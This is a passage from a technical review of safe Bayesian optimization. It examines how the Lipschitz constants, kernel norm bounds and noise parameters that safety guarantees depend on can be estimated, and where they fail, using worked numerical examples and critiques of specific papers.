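The 2017 paper *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference* (LACKI) turned the correction into a rule to apply during a run. The algorithm keeps its current estimate until the corrected slope between a new reading and an earlier one exceeds it, then raises the estimate to that slope. Each update only compares the new reading with earlier ones, so a controller can perform it in real time.

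The LACKI predictions converge to f as noiseless readings fill the domain. In *Lipschitz Interpolation*, Huang and colleagues extended this result to bounded random noise. But if E is correct, the estimate L̂ approaches the true constant L from below, so the radius rule usually certifies a radius that is too large and never one that is too small.

The correction can also hide steep stretches. If two readings a distance d apart have the same error, their corrected slope on a stretch of slope 2 is 2 − 0.1/d, which is 1.8 at a distance of 0.5, 1.0 at 0.1, and zero at 0.05. A steep drop only 0.05 wide will therefore often not affect the estimate.

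Choosing a cautious E makes this worse. A larger E shrinks the certified radius in the LoSBO rule, but it also lowers the estimate L̂, which enlarges the radius. Suppose readings at two inputs 0.25 apart differ by 0.5, and the engineer wants to certify a radius around a reading of 0.6. With E = 0.05, L̂ is 1.6 and the radius is 0.34. Doubling E to 0.1 lowers L̂ to 1.2 and enlarges the radius to 0.42.

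*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) also allows for errors in the recorded settings. If each can be off by up to a, the triangle inequality implies that two settings recorded at distance d may be as much as d + 2a apart, so the paper uses d + 2a as the divisor. It also shows that after (1/ε) ln(1/δ) random samples, with probability at least 1 − δ, less than a fraction ε of further samples would contradict the estimate. For ε = δ = 0.01, that takes 461 samples. This limits how often a steeper slope occurs but not how steep it is, so the remaining 1% can contain the drop that breaks the gearbox.

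### How much data an accurate estimate takes

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, derived lower bounds on the number of samples any estimator of L needs. They proposed an estimator, LCLS, whose sample requirement grows at the best possible rate, both without noise and with normal noise. LCLS divides the domain into cells, fits a linear function to the readings in each cell by least squares, and takes the steepest slope as its estimate of L.

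Fitting a line to many readings averages out the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the slope between two readings 0.1 apart has a standard error of 0.71, while the slope of a line fitted to 100 readings spread evenly over the same distance has one of 0.17. But the cells must be narrow to detect a short steep stretch, and slopes are harder to measure in narrow cells. For a function with bounded curvature, halving the total error takes cells half as wide with 16 times as many readings in each, which is 32 times as much data for one gain and 128 times as much for three. Even the best possible rate therefore requires more data than an engineer limited to 20 test runs can collect.

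More variables make the problem harder even without noise, because two random points are less likely to differ mainly in the direction in which f is steep. For example, f(x) = L·x₁ is equally steep everywhere. The slope between two random points in the unit square is at least 0.9L for about 28% of pairs, but with ten variables this falls to about one pair in 30,000. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that, for any Lipschitz function on the unit cube, the number of evaluations needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the number of variables.

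Their own estimator takes the largest observed slope and rounds it up to the next value on a fixed list, such as the powers of 1.1. Because of the rounding, it can reach or exceed the true constant after finitely many evaluations. It only takes one pair whose slope lies above the last listed value that is too small. If a random pair has such a slope with probability Γ, then after t random evaluations the estimate is high enough with probability at least

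1 − (1 − Γ)^⌊t/2⌋.

Reaching 99% takes 918 evaluations when Γ = 0.01 and about 18 million for the spike of width 0.001 discussed earlier. Γ depends on the unknown function, so the user cannot tell how many evaluations are needed.

### Two statistical approaches

In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) wanted a stable initial controller for a machine whose dynamics are partly unknown. They assumed that an archive of earlier operating data was available. Their program computes the slopes between pairs of archived points and fits a smooth probability density to those slopes by kernel density estimation. Its estimate of the Lipschitz constant L is the largest slope at which the density exceeds a small cut-off.

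The program then designs a controller that is stable for every unknown part with that Lipschitz constant, so its stability is only as certain as the estimate. Because each bump has some width, the estimate can lie above every observed slope. The size of that gap depends on the bump width and the cut-off. These have much the same role as Strongin's safety factor, which Chakrabarty and colleagues had rejected as provably unreliable.

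The other approach starts from a hypothesis test. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, from August 2026, assumes normal noise and at least four readings at each tested point. The test rejects a candidate constant if no function with that constant passes close enough to the average readings, given their standard errors. The smallest candidate that the test does not reject is a lower confidence bound on L.

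For example, suppose two gains are 0.1 apart and the engineer runs ten tests at each. The averages are 0.70 and 0.40, and both sample standard deviations are 0.1. The slope between the averages is 3, but the 95% lower bound is about 1.8. As the number of tested points grows, the bound converges to the true constant.

Despite its title, the paper gives no upper bound on L. It suggests that users who want a high estimate can accept a larger error probability α, which raises the lower bound. But even at α = 100%, the lower bound reaches only the steepest slope between averages (3 in the example). It can exceed the true L only if noise has exaggerated that slope.

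### Safe samples can miss the steep region

In safe learning, the engineer may take only safe samples, and at first these all lie near the starting point. The estimator's data therefore come from the part of f that the engineer already knows to be harmless. Tokmak and colleagues expect large changes in f precisely in the unsafe areas, for example in a system where the deviation from the target is multiplied by a at every step and grows exponentially once a exceeds 1.

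Suppose a deviation starts at 1, is multiplied by a at each step, and must not exceed 1 after 100 steps. The safety margin is f(a) = 1 − a¹⁰⁰, and every a up to 1 is safe. An engineer who has tested settings up to 0.95 will find a margin of 0.994 at 0.95 and a largest slope of about 0.62. A safety factor of 10 raises the slope estimate to 6.2, but the true slope at the edge of the safe region is 100. With the estimate of 6.2, the radius rule certifies everything up to about 1.11, although at a = 1.1 the deviation after 100 steps is nearly 14,000.

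In this example, more data from the tested region would not help, because the engineer could know the steepest slope there exactly and still certify a disastrous setting as safe.

Chakrabarty and colleagues rule out the problem by assuming that the region covered by the archive contains a slope as steep as any outside it. In their example, the unknown part is 1.5 sin(q), which is steepest at q = 0, so an archive that covers zero satisfies the assumption. If the archive only covered values between 1 and 2, the steepest slope in it would be 0.81 instead of 1.5. An archive of normal operation can easily have such a gap, because operators avoid settings where the machine behaves badly.

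*Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) describes an estimator for the modulus of continuity, which is the most that f can change over a given distance. It concentrates its samples using a rule that favours high upper confidence bounds, and its error tends to zero as the amount of data grows. This is an efficient way to look for the largest change on a computer model, but on a real machine, searching for the steepest region may lead to the settings that the engineer has to avoid.

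### The constant of a network and the constant of a machine

For a neural network, by contrast, an upper bound on L is easy to compute. A network alternates between multiplying its input by matrices of weights and applying a simple function to each resulting number, commonly max(z, 0), which has Lipschitz constant 1. A matrix can stretch distances by at most its norm, so the product of the matrix norms is a valid L for the whole network. This bound holds for every input, and computing it requires no samples because the weights are known.

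The product of the layers' matrix norms can be a very loose upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. For example, a network that computes max(x, 0) − max(x, 0) has two matrices, each with norm √2, so the product is 2. But the output is always zero, so the true constant is 0. Huang reports that computing a tight bound is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Slower methods based on convex or mixed-integer optimization give tighter bounds than the product.

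These methods bound the Lipschitz constant of a policy or a trained model, but not that of the real system. A network trained on 20 test runs can be smooth where the system's safety margin drops sharply. Huang cites work by Knuth and others that bounds the difference between a learned model and the real system. The bound uses a Lipschitz constant for that difference, which they also have to estimate from data.

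### Why the norm of a fitted curve is too small

Estimating B runs into the same difficulty. Suppose the readings have no noise, and let s be the interpolant, the function of smallest norm that passes through all of them. Its norm is √(yᵀK⁻¹y), which a computer can calculate directly. The remaining part f − s is orthogonal to s in the kernel's function space, and so

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖².

The norm of the interpolant is therefore a lower bound on the norm of f, and it rises as the engineer adds points. The second term is the part of f that the data do not determine, and it can be any size.

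As with slopes, noise can make this lower bound false. Under a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, two readings that differ by 0.1 and are taken at inputs 0.01 apart imply a norm of at least 10. Sensor errors of 0.05 with opposite signs can cause that difference even if f is flat.

The same identity also shows how much a good estimate would help. Without noise, as Wenzel and colleagues recall, the error at x is at most σₜ(x)·√(B² − ‖s‖²), where s is the interpolant. If B = 10 and ‖s‖ = 9, the multiplier on σₜ(x) falls from 10 to 4.4.

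### Random functions that fit the data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, estimate the hidden part by simulation. Their program draws thousands of random functions that agree with the readings up to noise. Each one is a sum of kernel bumps, with random centres and heights except for the bumps that make the function fit the data. The program can calculate the norm of every such function exactly. It then averages the norms and adds a margin for having drawn only q of them:

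B ≥ average + (largest possible norm − smallest possible norm) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2q)).

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded random numbers can be from its expected value. With a range of 10, q = 5,000 and δ = 0.1, the margin is only 0.17.

In a test with a function of norm 1, the program required B to be at least 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The guarantee that B is large enough depends on the separate assumption that the norm of f is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. If this is false, drawing more functions does not help, because it only makes the average more precise. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann acknowledge that the assumption can fail, particularly when f has a large norm and there is little data.

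In their 2025 paper, Tokmak and colleagues replaced the average with a high quantile. The program draws 1,000 random functions, sorts their norms, discards roughly the 78 largest and uses the next largest as B. They assume that the norm of f comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. If so, with 99% confidence over the random draws, B has at least a 90% chance of being large enough.

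They combine this with a confidence bound for δ = 0.01, so the guaranteed probability of a safe run is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. Nearly all of the allowed risk comes from the norm estimate. Discarding fewer functions would lower that risk, but it would also make B larger and exploration slower.

The program computes a new B in each round and, according to the proof, keeps the smaller of the old and new values. The printed algorithm instead keeps the larger, which would leave B at its infinite starting value. Under the proof's rule, a single underestimate is permanent. The stated guarantee is still 90% for all rounds together, which is hard to reconcile with this rule. If two estimates are each high enough with probability 90%, the chance that both are may be only 80%.

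### Is the true function one of the random ones?

Like the norm of f, the norm of each random function has two parts, one from the interpolant and one from the portion that the data leave open. The measured values affect only the first part, which is the lower bound already known. The second part depends on which settings the engineer tested and on the number and height of the bumps the user told the program to draw.

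In the 2025 experiments with one variable, the program drew about 500 bumps with heights between −1 and 1. The norm of their sum could reach 500, but positive and negative bumps mostly cancel, so before any data are collected it is typically about √(500/3) ≈ 13. With heights between −0.1 and 0.1, the typical norm would be about 1.3. The user has to pick a range before the first test, and a reading near the starting point gives little information about which range suits a drop far away.

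Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution from which nature draws f, and that their assumption amounts to a prior, a probability distribution over possible functions chosen in advance. They argue that assuming a tight bound B also restricts f in advance, while their method at least adjusts to the data. This is a fair defence against the charge of assuming more than SafeOpt does. However, their guarantee holds on average over functions from the assumed distribution, like the 95% of an ordinary GP interval, whereas a correct B gives a guarantee for the specific machine being tested.

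In their main test of the estimate, Tokmak and colleagues generated 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10. B was too small for two of them, or 1%, well within the allowed 10%. But the test functions resembled the functions that the program draws, because both were sums of randomly placed kernel bumps. In their own experiments, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe found violations with functions built from an orthonormal basis that did not appear with sums of kernel bumps. Tokmak and colleagues mention such bases as another way to draw the random functions.

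### Results in simulation and on a pendulum

Both papers show that an estimated norm can work better than a bad guess. The 2025 paper tested a function of norm 5. SafeOpt tried unsafe settings with B = 1 and failed to find the best setting in time with B = 25, while the new algorithm stayed safe and found the best setting. The 2024 paper reports a similar comparison for a function of norm 2.

In one of the 2024 tests, the user had limited the bump heights to 0.04, far too low for a function of norm 2. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 tried unsafe settings, and PACSBO did not. The theorem's assumption was probably false in that run, so the result does not support the theorem. PACSBO also uses a neural network, trained on artificial functions, to guess the norm. A good guess can compensate for random functions that are too smooth, but Tokmak, Schön and Baumann note that the formal guarantee then means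 little.

The 2025 algorithm also estimates separate norms for small cubes around the tested settings. A function that is smooth near the tested settings has a smaller norm there than on the whole domain, so the algorithm can explore faster. The cubes also allow a fine grid inside each one, which made searches with up to eight variables possible. In six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander exposed to wind and a running robot, the algorithm improved the initial controller without violating the constraint. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when given a small norm, and mostly explored little or stopped early when given a large one.

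The cubes help only if the estimate for each cube also holds in the untested part of that cube. In the example of the growing deviation, a cube around a = 0.95 that extends past 1 contains the steep region but no data from it.

Both algorithms also tuned two controller gains of a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm. PACSBO took 15 samples and the 2025 algorithm ran for 30 iterations, both without a failure. Each result comes from a single run, so at 95% confidence it is compatible with almost any failure probability.

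### Extrapolating the norm

Wenzel and colleagues instead use the rate at which the norm of the interpolant s rises as the points become denser. Let h be the fill distance, the largest distance from any setting to the nearest measured one. If f is somewhat smoother than the function space requires, ‖f − s‖ shrinks at least as fast as some power of h. They prove that, for kernels such as the Matérn family, this rate of decay and the extra smoothness determine each other.

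Their first algorithm computes the interpolant for a series of denser and denser grids, fits the curve

‖s‖² ≈ c − c′·hᵇ

and returns √c, the value that the curve predicts for h = 0. The calculation is easy to follow for f(x) = |x| between −1 and 1, with the kernel exp(−d) and evenly spaced points.

| Number of points | Norm of the interpolant |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 1.32 |
| 16 | 1.42 |
| Extrapolated | 1.54 |
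| True norm | 1.53 |

With up to 513 points, Wenzel and colleagues obtained 1.52753 for this function, compared with a true value of 1.52752.

The second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound. It fits a power of h to the norm of the change from one interpolant to the next, then sums all the changes that this fit predicts for still denser grids. Both algorithms were tested on six functions of one variable and three of two variables, with three Matérn kernels. In the 16 cases where the true norm was known and finite, the second algorithm was never off by more than 0.6%.

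The paper says that this algorithm always gave an upper bound, but in its table the result for sin(2πx) under the roughest kernel is 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. The difference is negligible in practice, but it shows that the output is an estimate and not a guaranteed bound. Wenzel and colleagues call the use of finitely many points partly heuristic. The theorem describes what happens as h approaches zero, and a function with a narrow spike follows the pattern only once the grid is fine enough to resolve the spike.

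They also applied the first algorithm to the controller of a simulated chemical reactor. The controller solves an optimization problem at every step, which can be too slow, so engineers replace it with a fast approximation. The estimated norm was 46, and the resulting error bound for an interpolant built from 50 random points held at all 10,000 points of a test grid.

That shows the bound was wide enough, but the reactor's safety also requires an error of at most 0.0051 everywhere. With a norm of 46 and the rough kernel used here, the simple bound B·σ would be that small only if the points were less than a millionth of a unit apart. Wenzel and colleagues recommend splitting the domain into regions with separate norms, because the controller is much smoother in some regions than in others.

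Because the reactor's controller is a computer program, it can be evaluated safely and without noise, as the method requires. The method also needs a dense grid, which limits it to a few variables. It does not yet cover the squared exponential kernel, for which the matching theory is missing. The authors list extending it to noisy or restricted evaluations as future work.

### Adjusting the width after violations

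*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) avoids estimating either constant. Its method, SAFE-BOCP, widens the confidence bound after an unsafe trial and narrows it after a safe one. The user chooses α, the acceptable share of unsafe trials over the whole run.

In simplified form, the algorithm keeps a score q that starts at 0. An unsafe trial raises q by η(1 − α), and a safe one lowers it by ηα, where η is a step size. The multiplier β grows with q and becomes infinite when q reaches 1. While q is 1 or more, the algorithm tries only the starting points known to be safe.

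The score can therefore never exceed 1 + η(1 − α). After T trials, V of them unsafe, it equals η(V − αT), and so

V ≤ αT + 1/η + 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, η = 1 and 100 trials, at most six trials can be unsafe. Using a slightly smaller target share of unsafe trials internally lowers this limit to the five the user allowed.

This argument makes no assumption about f, so the limit holds even if the kernel is wrong and the norm is infinite. A poor GP model only makes the search less efficient. The user still needs a safe starting point and a reliable way to tell whether a trial was unsafe. If the measurements of the constraint are noisy, the limit holds only with a chosen probability, and the user again has to know something about the noise.

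In return, SAFE-BOCP gives a much weaker guarantee than SafeOpt. SafeOpt's theorem limits the probability of any violation during the run, while SAFE-BOCP limits the number of violations and uses them to detect when β is too small. This suits tasks such as recommending films, where a bad suggestion does little harm, or running a machine that switches itself off before any damage occurs. If the user allows less than one unsafe trial in the whole run, SAFE-BOCP can guarantee this only by never leaving the starting points.

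## Noise that is heavy-tailed, uneven or of unknown size, 2018 to 2026

A good estimate of B does not help if the noise parameter R is wrong, because R enters the confidence multiplier β separately. In the earlier example with B = 10 and 20 unrelated measurements, an engineer who enters R = 0.01 when the true value is 1 gets a β of 11 instead of 111. Even safe methods designed for noisy constraint readings tend to assume that the amount of measurement noise is known. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes two that do.

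### Where the assumption fails

Some noise has no valid R, because its tails fall off more slowly than those of any normal distribution. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, give the example of delays in data networks with bursty traffic. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, add radar and lidar readings.

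Chowdhury and Gopalan also examined recordings from 41 light sensors in an office building. For each sensor, a statistical test rejected the normal distribution in favour of a heavy-tailed one. An R still exists for any sensor with a limited range, though it may be many times larger than the typical error.

Noise can also depend on the setting tested. Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, point out that when engineers tune physical systems, measurement noise often varies greatly with the chosen parameters. Guzman, Oliveira and Ramos (2020), in *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, found the same with controllers that choose actions partly at random, since the settings affect how much performance varies between runs. A single R then has to cover the noisiest setting, which may be untested.

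### Why measurements cannot bound R from above

Suppose a sensor is exact except that, with probability 0.001, its reading jumps by 10, up or down with equal chance. A series of 100 readings contains no jump about 90% of the time, and the engineer would then estimate R as zero. The true R is at least 0.32, the standard deviation of this noise.

The smallest valid R for this noise, which takes the values −10, 0 and 10, is about 2.6, eight times the standard deviation. Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions*, show how to calculate R for noise that takes three equally spaced values. R equals the standard deviation if the two outer values each have a probability of at least one in six, and is larger if they are rarer.

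To see at least one jump with 99% probability, the engineer would need 4,603 readings, and those could still miss a jump that occurs once in a million. However many readings the engineer takes, and whatever finite estimate of R they give, the noise could include a jump rare enough to be missed and large enough to make the estimate too small. Even jumps that occur once in a thousand readings are too frequent to ignore, because the chance of at least one in 20 tests is 2%, twice the failure probability in a guarantee with δ = 0.01.

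Researchers often use the measured variance in place of R². *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) does so in some of its experiments and notes that this generally underestimates R². *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024) calls such substitutes common but sometimes invalid. By contrast, *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023) states that the sub-Gaussian parameter can be estimated from data with strong convergence guarantees. Convergence is useful for a website that can learn from millions of visits, but less useful for an engineer who has to choose R before the first test run.

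Without any assumption about the size of the noise, no method can give finite confidence intervals for the mean that are valid for every distribution on an unbounded range. Bahadur and Savage proved this in 1956, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) restates it. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) concludes that the user must know in advance an upper bound on some moment, such as the variance.

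Some methods reduce how much a cautious guess at the noise level widens the confidence bound. Jun and Kim (2024), in *Noise-Adaptive Confidence Sets for Linear Bandits and Application to Bayesian Optimization*, consider functions that are linear in d known features. The user enters an upper limit σ₀ on the noise parameter, and the algorithm estimates the actual noise from the errors of its earlier predictions. Apart from constants and logarithms, the width of the bound is proportional to √(dσ² + σ₀²), where σ is the true parameter, instead of √(dσ₀² + σ₀²). With ten features, σ₀ = 1 and σ = 0.1, this makes the bound about a third as wide. But σ₀ still has to be a valid limit, and the width stays at least proportional to σ₀ however small σ is.

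*Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2025) handles an unknown variance by assuming that the variance of the squared noise is at most a constant c times the variance of the noise. For the jumping sensor, c must be at least 99.9, which is almost the square of the jump size. The user would therefore need to know roughly how large the jumps are, but 100 readings usually contain no jumps.

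### Noise that depends on the setting

Kirschner and Krause replace the single R with a function ρ(x), the sub-Gaussian parameter of the noise at setting x. Their estimator gives each reading a weight that depends on its own noise level. In the GP formulas, the matrix λI becomes a diagonal matrix Σ with the entries ρ(xᵢ)², and the multiplier becomes

β = B + √( ln det(I + Σ⁻¹K) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

If ρ is the same everywhere, this is the determinant formula with λ = R².

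Suppose ρ is 0.1 at the robot arm's factory setting and 1 at aggressive gains. After 20 readings at the factory setting, with B = 10, δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the half-width there is 0.32. Using R = 1 everywhere would widen it to 1.14, too wide to certify even the factory setting from an average of 0.70.

The narrower intervals require no extra data, but the user has to know ρ at every setting the algorithm tries. Kirschner and Krause assume that ρ is known and leave estimating it to future work. In safe learning, ρ is hardest to know at the edge of the safe set, where the algorithm is about to take its first reading. If the user enters 0.1 for ρ when the true value is 1, that reading gets a hundred times too much weight.

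### Truncating large readings

The 2019 method of Chowdhury and Gopalan works for noise that has no R. It sets every reading whose absolute value exceeds a threshold bₜ to zero, then fits the GP as usual. This limits the influence of any single reading but biases the prediction, so the method also widens the confidence bound. If the mean of the squared readings is at most v, the threshold and the multiplier after t measurements are

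bₜ = √v · t^(1/4)

β = B + (3bₜ/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The user must know v, which bounds the readings and not just the noise, so the user also needs a bound on |f|. For the light sensors, Chowdhury and Gopalan calculated v from the recordings, which is reasonable for testing performance but would not support a safety guarantee.

The resulting interval is much wider than the one for sub-Gaussian noise. Suppose |f| never exceeds 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.1, so that v = 1.01. With B = 10, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the half-width at the factory setting after 20 readings is 6.1, compared with 0.32 for sub-Gaussian noise with R = 0.1. Since the safety margin is at most 1, the engineer cannot certify anything. The threshold rises with t, so the half-width shrinks only like t^(−1/4), and halving it takes about 16 times as many readings instead of four times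 as many. Reaching 0.32 would take about seven million readings.

Chowdhury and Gopalan's second algorithm approximates the kernel with a finite number of features and truncates separately for each one. When the variance is finite, its multiplier no longer grows like t^(1/4), and its regret for the squared exponential kernel is close to the best possible. But with the 32 features they used in their experiments, its half-width in the example is about 18 after 20 readings. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) improves the long-run rates for Matérn kernels but still assumes a known moment bound.

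In one experiment, Chowdhury and Gopalan added noise of +10 or −10 at a single random setting and none elsewhere. After 10,000 rounds, the ordinary GP prediction was poor, while the truncated version was almost exact and its confidence interval contained the function everywhere. The threshold in round t was t^(1/4), which reaches 10 only in round 10,000, so the method removed nearly every jump. Smaller jumps would have started to pass the threshold earlier.

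A median-of-means estimator, which Chowdhury and Gopalan suggest for future work, would also need a known variance to give its interval a width.

### What each assumption costs

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, derive separate bounds for several classes of noise, including sub-exponential noise, whose tails may fall off like exp(−|ε|), more slowly than a normal distribution's. They bound the smoothing error and the noise error separately instead of expressing both as multiples of the posterior standard deviation.

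The table applies their single-point bounds to the 20 readings at the factory setting. It splits δ = 0.01 among 1,000 candidate gains and all rounds so that the bounds cover them all.

| What the user knows about the noise | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian with R = 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Sub-exponential with both parameters equal to 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Only that the standard deviation is at most 0.1 | 181 |

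Moderately heavier tails therefore increase the width only a little if the user knows their parameters. If the user knows only the variance, the width is more than a thousand times larger, because Chebyshev's inequality makes it grow with the square root of the number of gains and rounds covered instead of with the logarithm.

Teutsch and colleagues also tested a simulated controller under chi-squared noise, which is sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian. With the sub-exponential bound, the controller could find an action it could certify as safe from 71.6% of 1,000 starting states. With their variance-only bound or the 2019 truncation bound, it could not find one from any of them.

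These bounds assume the tested settings are fixed in advance, so applying the small half-widths in the table to SafeOpt would require a further proof.

### Simulating the noise

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann avoid a separate theory for each class of noise. They assume that a computer can draw random samples from the noise distribution, which may be heavy-tailed and may depend on the setting. The user chooses a per-step level ν and a confidence parameter κ, and the program bounds the noise in step t as follows:

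1. Set κₜ = 6κ/(π²t²). These values add up to κ over all steps.
2. Find the smallest number of draws m for which (1 − ν)ᵐ ≤ κₜ. (This is the condition for one unknown function. Several functions need more draws.)
3. Draw m noise values and take the largest absolute value as the bound Eₜ.

If a real error exceeded Eₜ with probability greater than ν, all m draws must have missed the most extreme part of the distribution, which has probability at most (1 − ν)ᵐ. With ν = κ = 0.01, the program needs 508 draws at step 1 and 1,104 at step 20. The draws are computer simulations, so they require no test runs.

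The confidence multiplier then uses the bounds from all steps so far:

β = B + √( Λ/(Λ + λ) ) · √( (E₁² + … + Eₜ²)/λ ),

where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of K. The formula replaces Nₜ, the measure of fitted noise in the determinant formula's proof, with its worst case for errors of the given size. It still requires a known norm bound B.

For normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, each Eₜ is typically between 0.3 and 0.4. The next table compares the resulting noise term (the part of β beyond B) with that of the determinant formula for λ = δ = 0.01.

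| Steps | Simulated bounds | Determinant, all at one setting | Determinant, unrelated settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 15 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| 200 | 50 | 4.4 | 30.5 |

The noise term of the simulation method grows like √t even when the engineer repeats the same test. The posterior standard deviation at that setting shrinks like 1/√t, so the two cancel and the noise hardly averages out. With B = 10, the half-width at that setting falls from 0.57 after 20 readings to 0.43 after 200, while the determinant formula's half-width falls from 0.32 to 0.10. LoSBO, which relies on a hard noise limit, has a similar weakness.

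The growth of β also undermines the guarantee that the algorithm will find the best reachable setting. Like SafeOpt's theorem, this guarantee requires the number of rounds t to exceed a multiple of β²γ, where γ is the information gain. Tokmak and colleagues observed that β grew no faster than √t in one experiment and inferred that the search finishes in finite time. But if β² grows in proportion to t, then β²γ grows at least as fast as t, and the condition may never hold. The safety proof does not depend on this condition.

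### From one step to a whole run

Their theorem states that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ν, with confidence 1 − κ in the simulated draws. The proof does not establish this, because ν applies to each step separately, while β at step t depends on the noise bounds from every step up to t. If each error has a 1% chance of exceeding its bound, the chance that all errors stay within their bounds is 82% over 20 steps and 13% over 200.

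The real risk is usually smaller, because an error above its own bound does no harm as long as the sum of the squared bounds is larger than the sum of the squared errors. With normal noise, the sum of the squared bounds is typically more than ten times as large.

The largest of 508 draws also tends to lie well beyond the 1% level. The real error comes from the same distribution as the draws, so it has at most a 1 in 509 chance of being the largest of all 509 values. Adding these chances over 20 steps gives about 2.2%, averaged over the simulated draws, which is a useful limit for a whole run but still more than twice the stated 1%.

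A user can repair the guarantee by dividing ν by the number of planned steps. For a 1% limit over 20 steps, ν becomes 0.0005, and the program needs about 10,200 draws at step 1 and 22,200 at step 20. The smaller ν raises the bounds Eₜ by about a quarter for normal noise. It would almost triple them for a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy tails.

### The experiments

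Tokmak and colleagues used ν = 0.1 in all their experiments. At that level, the guaranteed probability that all errors stay within their bounds is 12% for 20 errors and less than one in a billion for 200.

The first experiment used a random function of norm 1 and uniform noise between −0.001 and 0.001. The new algorithm and a standard SafeOpt-type method with the correct R both found the maximum safely.

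In the second experiment, the noise at setting a was |a|/5 times a Student's t variable with ten degrees of freedom, so it was uneven and too heavy-tailed to be sub-Gaussian for any R. The standard method tried unsafe settings, and the new one did not. However, the standard method used R = 0.00001, while the noise at a = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.11, more than 10,000 times as large. Its β was therefore almost equal to B, with almost no allowance for noise. The experiment shows the danger of setting R far too low, but a more sensible value might also have kept the standard method safe in that run.

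The third experiment tuned two controller parameters of a simulated Franka Emika robot arm that had to reach a target point. The constraint required the distance to the target to shrink fast enough, and the settings with the highest rewards were close to violating it. Starting from one safe setting, the algorithm improved the reward over 200 iterations without a violation. It assumed Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere. The determinant formula already covers that case with a smaller noise term, so the experiment provides little evidence about heavy-tailed or uneven noise.

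### Knowing the distribution instead of R

The simulation method needs one specific distribution, whereas a value of R covers a whole family of them. This requirement is stronger but sometimes easier to meet, for example when a manufacturer has characterised a sensor in detail.

For users who know only R, Tokmak and colleagues suggest drawing from a normal distribution with standard deviation R, which they describe as having the heaviest tails that the sub-Gaussian condition allows. This distribution has the largest moment-generating function the condition allows, but other allowed distributions can produce some large errors more often. The jumping sensor, for which R is about 2.6, has an error of at least 10 once in 1,000 readings, while a normal distribution with standard deviation 2.6 produces one about once in 10,000.

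They also plan to learn the noise distribution from data. If an engineer built such a model from 100 readings of the jumping sensor, there would be about a 90% chance that the readings contained no jump. In that case, every simulated draw would be zero, no matter how many the program made, and β would include no allowance for noise.
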